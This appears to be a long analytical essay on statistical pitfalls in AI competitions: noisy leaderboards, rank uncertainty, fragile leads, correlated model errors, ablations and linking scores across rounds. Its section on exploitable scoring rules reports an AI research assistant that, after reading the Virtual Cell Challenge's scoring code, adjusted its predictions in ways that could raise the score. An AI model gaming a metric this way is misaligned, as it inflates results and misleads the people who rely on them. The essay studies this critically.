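A system's score can also drop only slightly on new data after a month of tuning. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team used an AI research assistant to enter the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predicted how human cells respond when researchers suppress particular genes. After 47 official submissions, the team's final entry had a validation score of 0.2342. It scored 0.2199 on three new cell lines, which the organisers scored only once. The entry ranked 123rd of 1,458 teams on the validation leaderboard and 102nd of 807 on the final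 one, but these ranks are hard to compare because nearly half the teams were missing from the final.

Hidden tasks remove the advantage of a lucky public score, but luck also helps decide who wins on the private leaderboard. Averaging two runs reduces the AIMO 3 baseline's noise from 1.7 to 1.2 problems. This shrinks the winner's expected lead over the average from 5.5 problems to 3.9 in the illustration with 1,000 equal entries.

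An organiser can reduce it further by rerunning the leaders. Suppose the ten best of those 1,000 entries each run ten more times. Only the new scores should count, because the organiser chose these entries for their high original scores. The noise in each new average is then about 0.5 problems, and the highest of the ten averages would be expected to exceed that entry's true level by only 0.8 problems. At five hours per run, this takes 500 hours on one H100, compared with 50,000 hours to rerun every entry ten times. Reruns on the same problems cannot remove the advantage of an entry whose strengths happen to suit those problems, so a close contest for a large prize may also need new ones.

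The same bias can arise inside one system. Moshkov and colleagues report that the AI judges in their Nemotron entry at the 2026 IMO estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from two problems where the judges gave credit to flawed proofs. A system that picks the best-rated proof out of hundreds is likely to find some that its judges overrate.

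### Putting a range on a rank

A leaderboard could show a range beside each rank, such as "3rd to 11th". The bootstrap is one way to calculate this range. A program draws 50 problems at random from the 50 in the test, with repeats, so some problems count several times and others drop out. It then rescores and ranks all the entries on this sample. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of an entry's ranks form its range. The program has to use the same sample for all entries each time, or the benefit of shared tasks is lost.

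The bootstrap resamples the observed results, including any luck in them. A lucky winner therefore keeps some of its advantage in every sample, so its range can look better than it should.

Another method is to run a paired test on every pair of entries. An entry's best plausible rank is one more than the number of entries that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of entries minus the number that are clearly worse. But this requires many tests. With 100 entries there are 4,950 pairs, and at the 5% level up to about 250 of these could look different even if all the entries were equally good.

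A simple but strict correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. One entry would then have to solve at least 18 problems that the other failed, and fail none that the other solved. Less strict corrections exist, but a 50-problem contest with many good entries will still usually produce a leading group instead of a clear winner. The organiser can give the prize to the top score, as the rules require, and also publish the leading group.

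Some leaderboards already report their uncertainty. *Position* (Oh, 2026) cites Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, and FEV-Bench, a forecasting test. FEV-Bench's uncertainty intervals show that the gaps between top models are often too small to count as real differences.

### Leads that depend on a few tasks

A lead can be too large to be noise and still come from a small part of the test. Oh examined ten public leaderboards for this, taking up to 20 of the top models from each and comparing them in pairs. All ten are fixed leaderboards that average scores over several tasks or datasets, but the same checks work for a simultaneous evaluation. For each pair, Oh calculated the difference between the two models on every task and applied three tests:

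- Effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. A value of 0.2 or less fails.
- Win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average does better. A value of 60% or less fails.
- Breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would wipe out the lead. A value of 20% or less fails.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of the three. A little over half of the 1,702 pairs were fragile. The table gives the results for five of the leaderboards, with the time-series test scored in two ways. The "significant" column is the share of pairs with p below 0.05 in a Wilcoxon test, a standard paired test.

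| Leaderboard | Tasks | Significant | Small effect | Low win rate | Low breakdown point | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language) | 57 | 75% | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language) | 21 | 49% | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 9% | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| TabArena, binary (data tables) | 30 | 44% | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench (time series), absolute error | 72 | 58% | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
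| TSFM-Bench (time series), squared error | 72 | 65% | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same datasets. Squaring the errors gives the largest errors much more weight, so a single unusual dataset can determine which model leads. On TabArena, two families of methods each do best on different kinds of data, so which method wins on average depends on the mix of datasets. On HELM MMLU, fragile comparisons were most frequent among the ten best models, whose order people pay most attention to.

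A comparison that passes all three tests is not necessarily significant. Over half the speech-recognition pairs passed, but only 9% were significant, because eight datasets are too few to establish most differences. The tests measure how evenly a lead is spread over the tasks, while a standard error measures how uncertain the lead is.

This also weakens Oh's argument that adding tasks does not reduce fragility. Oh found that the failure rates on HELM MMLU stayed about the same when the analysis used only 7 of the 57 subjects. But we should expect stable rates, because none of the three measures should shrink or grow systematically with the number of tasks. More tasks would still make the average more precise.

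In the example with entries A and B, the effect size is just over 0.2, so A barely passes that test. Its breakdown point is only 8%, because removing four of the six problems that only A solved would produce a tie. Its win rate would be 12% by Oh's formula, which counts every tie against the leader. That formula suits averages over whole datasets, where ties are rare. For single problems, leaving out the ties makes more sense and gives A six wins out of eight, or 75%.

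Oh accepts that someone who only needs the best average on exactly this mix of tasks can ignore a low win rate, but points out that the model with the highest overall average could be a bad choice for tutoring chemistry. Oh recommends that authors say such a model ranks first on the benchmark, and reserve "state of the art" for broader evidence.

### Scoring rules that every team can exploit

Adding problems and runs cannot correct a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. Testing all the systems at the same time does not help either, because every team faces the same rule and can exploit the same flaw. One example of such a rule is the IOL-AI Challenge's partial credit for matching characters.

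Mathematics contests that check only the final number have a similar weakness. Balunovic and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead, because a model may reach the right answer without sound reasoning. AIMO 3 required a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so a blind guess would almost never be right. But a system can use code to work out small cases, spot a pattern and submit the number the pattern predicts, without proving that the pattern continues. A correct answer found this way earns the same credit as a full solution. Two of the prompts in *Model Capability Dominates* told the model to look for such patterns, though one of them also asked for a proof or a direct calculation. Neither prompt reliably beat the baseline.

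The Virtual Cell Challenge has a flaw that teams could exploit more directly. Its 2026 score is the average of six measures, each scaled so that a crude prediction (the average response to all the gene suppressions) gets 0 and a repeat of the real experiment gets 1. One measure is the squared error of the predicted response, but every error above a fixed threshold scores 0, so making a prediction even worse doesn't lower its score on this measure. A team could therefore exaggerate its predictions to gain on another measure, such as the one that rewards predictions that are easy to match to the right gene. One of the remaining measures also penalizes errors in size, which would limit the gain. The scoring code is public, so every team could look for such trade-offs.

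Wang and colleagues do not report that teams did this on a large scale. All their own early entries scored 0 on squared error, and one of their first improvements came partly from enlarging the predicted effects when this could not lower their score on that measure. After a researcher noticed the zeros, the AI system began to track the raw error, and the next improvement was the largest of the campaign. Later, after reading the scoring code, the system enlarged the differences between its predictions for different genes. The researchers defend this as correcting a known weakness of such models, and it may be both biologically sound and a way to raise the score. Their account shows that the scoring rule could be exploited, but not that anyone won by exploiting it.

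If every team exploited a flaw equally, the ranking might stay the same even though all the scores overstated what the systems could do. If only some teams did, they would move up the ranking for the wrong reason. Organisers can check for both problems by scoring the final entries with a second, secret measure, or by asking specialists to grade a sample, as the linguistics olympiad's jury did.

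## When many simultaneous entries count as reproduction

If one team reports that a method works, the result may depend on luck, a bug or a detail the team forgot to mention. Researchers usually find this out when another group tries to reproduce the result. Sculley and colleagues argue that a contest provides this check immediately. The strength of the check depends on which result the teams reproduce and how independent they are.

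### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing on new tasks

People use the word "reproduction" for three different activities:

- Rerunning means running the original code again on the same tasks. It catches reporting errors and shows how much the score varies by chance.
- Rebuilding means that another group writes its own version of the method. If this version also works, the result probably did not come from a bug or an undocumented detail in the original code.
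- Replication on new tasks means looking for the same result on tasks that the first group did not use. It shows whether the finding holds beyond the original test.

Researchers often fail to find independent evidence for other people's published findings. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 published claims. At least half of these attempts had a 99.6% chance or better of detecting an effect of the original size, yet only 151 (55%) found a significant result in the same direction.

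In a round with sealed execution, the organiser always checks a team's claimed score, because the official score comes from running the team's code on the organiser's machine. But rerunning the code does little to test the method itself, since code that exploits a leak will exploit it again.

Rebuilding happens only if several teams implement the same idea separately, and organisers do not normally ask them to. Running copied code does not count as rebuilding. The teams in first and fifth place at the IOL-AI Challenge ran the same script, so one was rerunning the other's work. Open code makes rerunning easier but may discourage rebuilding, because a team that can download a working program has little reason to write its own.

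The hidden tasks behind the final ranking provide limited replication, because they are new but usually of the same kind as the public ones. Some hosts test the solutions further. Sculley and colleagues cite OpenVaccine, a contest on predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. Its hosts later confirmed that the solutions also worked on much longer RNA sequences than those in the contest.

Contests can also make failed experiments public. According to Sculley and colleagues, contests encourage or often require teams to share code, data and unsuccessful attempts, and competitors often care more about recognition than about prizes. *Model Capability Dominates*, for example, includes a long list of changes that did not reliably beat the baseline. But a few such reports do not show how common the practice is, and a team that hopes to win has a reason not to share until the contest is over.

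### The 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge

The Black-Box Optimization Challenge, a contest that ran from July to October 2020, provided unusually strong evidence on a scientific question. It compared ways of choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training a machine-learning model. Testing each combination takes a training run. Random search tries combinations at random. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to build a statistical model of how the settings affect performance, then tries the combinations that look most promising.

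Few researchers used Bayesian optimisation at the time. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of papers from two leading conferences. At least 80% of the papers at each tuned hyperparameters, but no more than 7% used anything other than manual tuning, random search or grid search (trying every combination on a fixed grid).

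The organisers openly hoped to show that Bayesian optimisation was better. Two of them had helped create TuRBO, one of the Bayesian packages they supplied to entrants, and another worked for SigOpt, a company that sells hyperparameter tuning. But the entrants wrote their own programs, and the scoring was automatic.

Each entry had to tune models with almost no information about them. It could propose 16 batches of eight combinations of settings, 128 in total, with 40 seconds of computing time per batch. It had no network access, and in the final the organisers replaced the names of the settings with labels such as P1 and P2. They used 60 hidden problems for the public leaderboard and another 60 for the final ranking. Because the entries made random choices, the organisers ran each one 30 times on every final problem, and 100 times for the top 20 teams.

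A score of 0 meant doing no better than a single random guess, and 100 meant finding the best known settings every time. The organisers also calculated how many random trials would have produced the same score.

| Entry | Score | Random trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (1st place) | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| NVIDIA (2nd place) | 92.9 | 12,089 |
| TuRBO (supplied package) | 88.9 | 2,756 |
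| Scikit-Optimize (supplied package) | 88.1 | 2,114 |
| OpenTuner (supplied package) | 76.9 | 156 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. Random search would have needed about 15,500 trials to match what the winner did with 128. All of the top 20 teams used a statistical model to choose their next trials. Several existing packages, which different groups had written before the contest, also used such a model and beat random search with their default settings. These packages are true rebuilds, so they make it convincing that model-based search beats random search, even if many of the 61 teams had borrowed from one another.

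The number 61 is weaker evidence than it looks. A team could beat random search without Bayesian optimisation, as OpenTuner narrowly did with evolutionary methods. The 60 final problems were also less varied than 60 unrelated problems would be, because they combined only six types of model, five datasets and two scoring measures.

The contest is weaker evidence about which Bayesian method is best. When the organisers resampled the repeated runs, the same five teams almost always ranked highest, and in the same order 90% of the time. This shows that the order was not due to lucky runs, but the analysis kept the 60 problems fixed, so it doesn't show who would win on other problems. Huawei led NVIDIA by only 0.6 points, compared with almost 18 over random search.

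A small bug also stopped the AutoML.org team's code from running, which kept it out of the ranking. The corrected version would have come third. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a later survey, credits the challenge's benchmarks with helping to drive progress on HEBO and Squirrel, the optimisers behind the Huawei and AutoML.org entries.

### How many independent entries are there?

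The effective number of entries is a way of measuring how much entries have in common. Suppose N entries have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of entries has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For fully independent entries, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

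With 1,000 entries and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Ten entries with the same correlation provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, so the other 990 add very little. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many teams enter. If the correlation were only 0.01, the effective number for the same 1,000 entries would be about 91.

The top ten entries in the IOL-AI Challenge were closer to ten ways of running one small model than to ten separate trials, and their results were probably highly correlated. Eight ran the same 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, one ran another Qwen model of that size, and the tenth ran a smaller one. Sánchez and colleagues report that none of the ten produced an exact match on either of the tasks in Iquito, an Amazonian language, and that all ten scored zero on translating from English into Komnzo. Larger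 models without the contest's limits did better on the tasks in both languages, so the tasks were not impossible.

The ARC Prize winners were somewhat more varied. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three best entries as of 30 June in a contest where systems must work out how to play unfamiliar games. The second- and third-placed teams both started from the official template, used the model Gemma-4-31B and had it look at pictures of the board before choosing an action. The winner, Tufa Labs, used Qwen 3.6 27B and let it write and run Python code. The top three therefore contained about two designs. ARC Prize encouraged newcomers to start from a copy of a template or a winning entry, which is a sensible way to get better systems but will make later entries less independent.

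### Models from different developers make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance with three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

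Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. These percentages cannot replace ρ in the formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

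Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated an effective number. Nine models from seven developers had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people chose. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

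Some of this correlation is harmless, since even independent systems tend to fail on the same hard tasks. The corresponding effective number for human annotators was 5.8, so people were not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different items hard.

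*Model Capability Dominates* appears to contradict these findings, but its estimates don't depend on what the model answered. It reports 19 estimates of the correlation between repeated attempts by one model, all negative, and concludes that the attempts are already about as independent as they can be. But it calculates each estimate from a single problem, which reduces its formula to −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the result is always −0.143. A real estimate would have to compare results across many problems, including those that every attempt solved or every attempt failed, which the paper leaves out.

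Even an accurate average correlation does not show how often all the entries fail together. Suppose three systems each fail half the tasks, and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they fail together on one task in eight. But there could instead be four equally common outcomes: all three systems fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or only the third fails. Each system still fails half the tasks and each pair is still uncorrelated, yet all three fail together on one task in four. The formula gives an effective number of three in both cases.

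Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an excess of this kind among 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, and the 95% interval for the true share runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A contest problem that many different models fail may still be solvable.

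These studies tested existing models, most of them with simple prompts, so their correlations may not apply to contest entries with different tools and training. Organisers could easily calculate the figure for their own contests because they have every entry's result on every task. Readers would learn much more if organisers published it alongside the number of teams.

### Why combining entries rarely beats the winner

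Sculley and colleagues believe that combining Kaggle submissions gains little because the contests have already extracted nearly all the signal in the data. This is plausible for a contest on predicting sales, for example, where randomness in the outcome limits how accurate any system can be. It is less convincing for mathematics problems, which have definite answers. According to *Model Capability Dominates*, commercial models with enough computing power solved all 50 problems from AIMO's second contest, far more than the winning entry did, though it may not have been possible to solve them all within the contest's limits.

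Kohli's panel illustrates the other explanation, that the entries make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar tests, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than the best model, because weaker models with correlated errors outvoted the best one.

The winning entry may also already combine several methods. The ten best teams in the Black-Box Optimization Challenge all combined methods, and so did the Netflix winners. If teams have spent months finding out which methods complement each other, an organiser will probably gain little by averaging their final submissions.

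Finally, the entries may contain useful differences that the organiser cannot use. On one set of questions, Chen's best model answered 92.3% correctly, while 96.7% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question. The most successful closed only 9% of the gap, and that gain could have been due to chance.

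An organiser could narrow down the explanation by reporting the share of tasks that at least one entry solved. If that share is much higher than the winner's score, the entries have different strengths and the problem is how to combine them. If the two are about the same, either the entries share the same weaknesses or no system can solve the remaining tasks, and the organiser could try a much stronger model on those tasks to find out which. This works best when answers are hard to guess, because among thousands of entries some will guess an easy answer correctly.

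### What made the winner win?

A contest ranks complete systems, but people usually want to know which technique to copy. The winner's favourite technique may have contributed little to the result, which could also come from a better model, more careful tuning or luck. To show that the technique mattered, someone has to remove it, leave everything else unchanged and run the system again on the same tasks. This test, called an ablation, needs enough runs to distinguish the technique's effect from run-to-run noise.

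A technique's popularity among the winners is not enough to show that it works. All of the top ten teams in the Black-Box Optimization Challenge combined methods, but this would be weak evidence that combining methods helps if the other 55 teams did so too. Six of the ten used TuRBO. Turner and colleagues suggest that TuRBO may suit this kind of problem, or that teams may have started from the best package in the starter kit.

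NVIDIA's second-placed entry came closer to a controlled test. It took half of each batch from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, without changing either package. The organisers had also run each package alone on the same problems. The packages scored 88.9 and 88.1 alone and 92.9 combined, which is good evidence that combining them caused the improvement. TuRBO alone sometimes did badly, for example when tuning random forests, and the combination seems to have avoided these failures. Two separately started copies of TuRBO might have avoided them too, but nobody tested that. Turner and colleagues call for ablations to explain why combining works so well.

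In another experiment after the contest, the organisers reran every submission with the real names of the settings visible, so that a program could start from values that had worked on similar problems. Four teams whose programs used the names improved greatly, while those whose programs ignored them saw no significant change. The organisers had changed nothing else, so the names must have caused the improvement. Any organiser who has the submitted code can run such tests.

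A system's description can be misleading. The third-placed ARC Prize entry has a framework that can generate several possible actions, score them and choose the best, but according to ARC Prize, the run that earned its top score had all these features switched off. The second-placed team built its system so that it could turn features on and off and measure their effects. Tufa Labs attributes its own improvement to better base models and to letting the model see images as well as text, and reports that hand-made tools made the results worse. This may be right, but the ranking can't confirm it, because Tufa Labs' system differed from the other two in both model and design.

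Sánchez and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of techniques from the submissions. In 21 teams that had made runs both with and without voting among several answers, the runs with voting scored 2.08 points higher on average. Asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, was associated with a drop of 4.66 points in ten teams. Because these comparisons are within teams, the gain from voting can't be explained by good teams using it more often. But a team's later runs usually contain several improvements at once, so other changes may account for some of the gain. The results are a good guide to which ablations to run first.

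### Seventy analyses of one brain-imaging dataset

In a 2020 neuroscience study without a leaderboard, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same data (*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*). The data were brain scans of 108 people making decisions under risk (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). Each hypothesis was that activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the task. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis; an even split would have been 50%.

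*Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on brain images, points out that most later authors have cited this study only as evidence of disagreement, although the results behind the yes-or-no answers were much more consistent. Each team calculated the strength of the evidence at every point in the brain and then applied a cutoff. Before the cutoff, the maps from a large group of teams were strongly correlated, but a small difference near the cutoff could turn a yes into a no. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the results across teams, they found a significant consensus about which regions were active. A contest ranking can similarly exaggerate small differences by separating entries with nearly identical results.

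However, all 70 teams analyzed data from the same 108 people. If those people were unusual in some way, every team's analysis had the same error, and pooling could not remove it. Similarly, a thousand teams in a contest with 50 problems can establish very precisely how well a method does on those problems, but someone has to write new ones to find out whether the result holds for other problems.

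The brain-imaging teams may well have been more independent than most contest teams, since they had no public score to improve and used 70 different sequences of analysis steps. In the IOL-AI Challenge, where teams could see each other's scores and code, the leading entries converged on much the same method. But a contest has the advantage of an answer key, which the brain study lacked, so nobody could check whether the majority of its teams were right.

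Studies with human analysts also have trouble explaining why conclusions differ, because people choose their own methods. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) avoided this problem in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* by using AI agents. They tested four language models with five sets of instructions on three datasets, in 4,946 runs. Some instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, while others told the agent to look hard for supporting evidence. Between these two extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Because the researchers assigned the instructions, they could conclude that the instructions caused the change.

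A contest organiser could borrow this design by running every leading harness with every leading model on the same hidden tasks. Five harnesses and five models would make 25 combinations, which many contests could afford to run. The results would show how much of the winner's lead came from its model, how much from its harness, and whether the two worked especially well together.

AI agents would be a poor substitute for independent human teams, though. One of the three datasets came from an earlier study of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares 29 human analyses of this question with analyses by AI agents. The agents' conclusions formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly. This is only one dataset, and a famous one. In pilot runs,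 some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

### Repeating the procedure instead of the test

Sculley and colleagues see a basic conflict between reproducibility, which requires sharing the tasks, and robustness, by which they mainly mean protection against leakage. If the field has to choose, they prefer robustness. They propose replacing fixed tests with a procedure that organisers can repeat with new tasks, and treating each result as a record of one point in time.

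The conflict is less severe for a system that no longer changes. Publishing the tasks after a round cannot contaminate an entry whose weights and code were final before the round began. Anyone could rerun that entry years later, without network access, and check its score on the original tasks. An organiser can therefore publish everything once a round is over, then write new tasks for the next one because systems trained or adjusted after publication could benefit from the answers. The main exception is a commercial model that its developer updates or withdraws, because outsiders can then no longer rerun the version that was tested.

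Repeating the procedure tests whether a finding holds, even if the scores change. A second Black-Box Optimization Challenge with different datasets would produce different scores, but Bayesian optimisation should again beat random search by a wide margin. The 2020 challenge included a small repetition of this kind, because its public and final leaderboards used separate sets of 60 problems from the same source. Turner and colleagues report that most teams kept their gains on the second set.

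For this to work, the organisers have to write down the procedure in detail, including how they find and screen the tasks, what limits they set, how they grade the answers and which comparison they want to make. Between June and October, First Proof changed its grading and began letting some entries search the web, so its October round was a new test with a similar purpose. A shared procedure is not enough to compare scores from two rounds, since one set of tasks may be harder.

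Sculley and colleagues also want researchers to pool findings from many contests, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If the same few open models dominate ten contests, the effective number of entries is small, and a technique that succeeds in all ten may work only with those models. Pooled findings would be more convincing if different organisers ran the contests, because one group can easily repeat a mistake each time it prepares the data.

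## Comparing results from different rounds

New tasks keep a round fair, but a higher top score than in the previous round could mean either that the systems improved or that the tasks were easier. By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems in October than in June. Both used newer models, which probably helped, but the problems and some of the rules had also changed. No June entry ran again unchanged, so nobody can measure how much of the gain came from better AI.

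The organisers could have learned more by also giving the October problems to GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's June entry. If it had solved seven of them, as GPT-6 Astra did, the results would have shown no progress by OpenAI. Giving Astra the June problems would be less reliable because First Proof had published the solutions and Astra may have trained on them.

### Systems and tasks that return

An anchor is an unchanged system, task or human group that organisers include in several rounds so that they can link the scores. The simplest anchor is an old system run again. Its model, code, prompts and computing limits have to stay the same, which is easiest with an open model that the organisers can store. The system should also score somewhere in the middle. Humanize got none of the October problems right, so if it also scored zero in the next round, nobody could tell whether the problems had become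 harder.

Organisers can also keep some tasks secret after a round and reuse them in a later one, so that entries from both rounds can be compared directly on those tasks. This works best with sealed execution. Running an unchanged system on both the reused and the new tasks can help reveal a leak. If later entries beat it by 20 points on the reused tasks but by only five on the new ones, they have probably had some exposure to the reused tasks, unless the two sets test different skills.

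LiveBench, a test of language models, replaces only part of its question set at each update. Its designers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each time, renewing the whole set in about six updates. If a system scores 30 points lower on the new questions than on the ones they replaced, its average falls by only five points. The organisers can update an older system's score by running it on only the new questions. However, the remaining questions have had more time to enter training data, which may give newer models an advantage on them.

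Finally, organisers can use the results from all rounds to estimate task difficulty and system ability together. The rounds still need some overlap in systems or tasks, but no single system or task has to appear in every round.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The simplest model of this kind gives each system one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. If p is the probability that the system solves the task, then

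ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. A system whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by one has a 73% chance of solving it.

Models like this come from school testing, where students often answer overlapping sets of questions. *An IRT forecasting model* extends the approach to people who predict events. A forecaster's average score depends partly on which events they chose, so the paper estimates the forecasters' expertise and the features of the events on the same scale.

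In the following example, an unchanged baseline takes part in two rounds. Entry X takes part only in the first and entry Y only in the second. The log-odds are in brackets.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% (−0.41) | 30% (−0.85) |
| X | 55% (0.20) | |
| Y | | 50% (0.00) |

X has a higher score than Y, but the baseline did worse in round two, which suggests that the tasks in that round were harder. X leads the baseline by 0.61 and Y leads it by 0.85, so Y is ahead of X by 0.24. Adding Y's lead of 0.85 to the baseline's round-one score of −0.41 gives a predicted round-one score for Y of 0.44, or about 61%.

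With n tasks, the variance of a score's log-odds is roughly 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the score. For 50 tasks per round, the variances are 0.083 and 0.095 for the baseline's two scores, 0.081 for X and 0.080 for Y. If the four scores are independent, the variances add up to 0.339, so the standard error of Y's lead is √0.339, or 0.58. An approximate 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.90 to 1.38, so either system could be ahead. Each round would need about 1,200 tasks for a lead of 0.24 to equal two standard errors.

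Treating the scores as independent probably exaggerates the error, because the baseline was tested on the same tasks as X in one round and as Y in the other. As in any paired comparison, some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. If results within each round were as strongly correlated as those of entries A and B in the earlier 50-problem example, the standard error would be about 0.34, and the order of X and Y would still be unknown.

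The calculation also assumes that the baseline's ability, the conditions and the grading did not change, and that the new tasks were harder for every system by the same amount. The last assumption is often doubtful. Suppose round two had more geometry, and the baseline was unusually bad at it. The baseline's score would then make the round look harder for Y than it was, and Y would get too much credit. Oh found that many leads depend on a few tasks, which is a reason to doubt that a single number can describe a system's ability.

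The example also applies the model to average scores, as if all the tasks in a round were equally difficult. With results for each task, organisers can estimate each task's difficulty separately.

Using several baselines as anchors is better than using one. Five baselines like the one in the example could reduce the standard error from 0.58 to about 0.44 if their errors were independent. Having several would also help test the model. If three dropped by 0.4 between rounds and the other two did not drop, a single change in difficulty would not explain the results.

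A more complicated statistical method cannot replace an anchor, meaning a system, task or human group common to both rounds. The statistical model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding one to every ability and every difficulty in round two would not change its predictions. Without an anchor, organisers have to make an assumption, for example that the two sets of tasks are equally hard on average.

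### When an anchor disappears or has seen the tasks

Developers regularly withdraw old models. Before they lose an anchor, the organisers should run it alongside its replacement in at least one round. They can then compare the first round with later ones through a chain of anchors, but each link adds error. If the organisers used a different anchor for each step from round one to round five, and every link were as uncertain as the baseline in the example, the standard error of Y's lead over X would be about 0.94 instead of 0.58. If an anchor is withdrawn without such an overlap, and nothing else connects the rounds, the organisers can't compare earlier rounds with later ones.

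An anchor that was exposed to the tasks beforehand is worse than no anchor, because it leads to a wrong comparison that looks normal. If the baseline's developer had trained it on some of the round-two tasks, it might have scored 40% again instead of 30%. The organisers would then wrongly conclude that the rounds were equally hard and put X ahead of Y by 0.20, reversing their order.

When the anchor is a set of old tasks, contamination has the opposite effect and makes a newer system that has seen them appear better than it is. Organisers who notice either problem should remove the affected system or tasks from the link and rely on other anchors, which is another reason to have several.

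### Metaculus tests people and bots on the same questions

Forecasting offers some of the best examples of linked rounds because people can attempt the same questions as the systems. People are a useful reference point because accuracy alone doesn't show how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that correctly predicting that the sun will rise shouldn't impress anyone.

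Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a tournament called FutureEval every four months for AI forecasting programs, or bots. The spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

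For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten bots into one and does the same for the professionals, usually by taking the median. It then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 60% and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots' score is −9.5. A negative average means the professionals did better.

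Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot that was merely lucky on those questions has no advantage in the comparison.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons that included professionals. The last interval in the table is an estimate based on the published p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
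|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In summer 2026 the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because the uncertainty interval is wide enough for either team to have a true lead of six points. A year before the spring season, the professionals had led by 20 points. The bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did in that earlier season, and about 0.3% lower in summer 2026.

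The tie is between teams of ten. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

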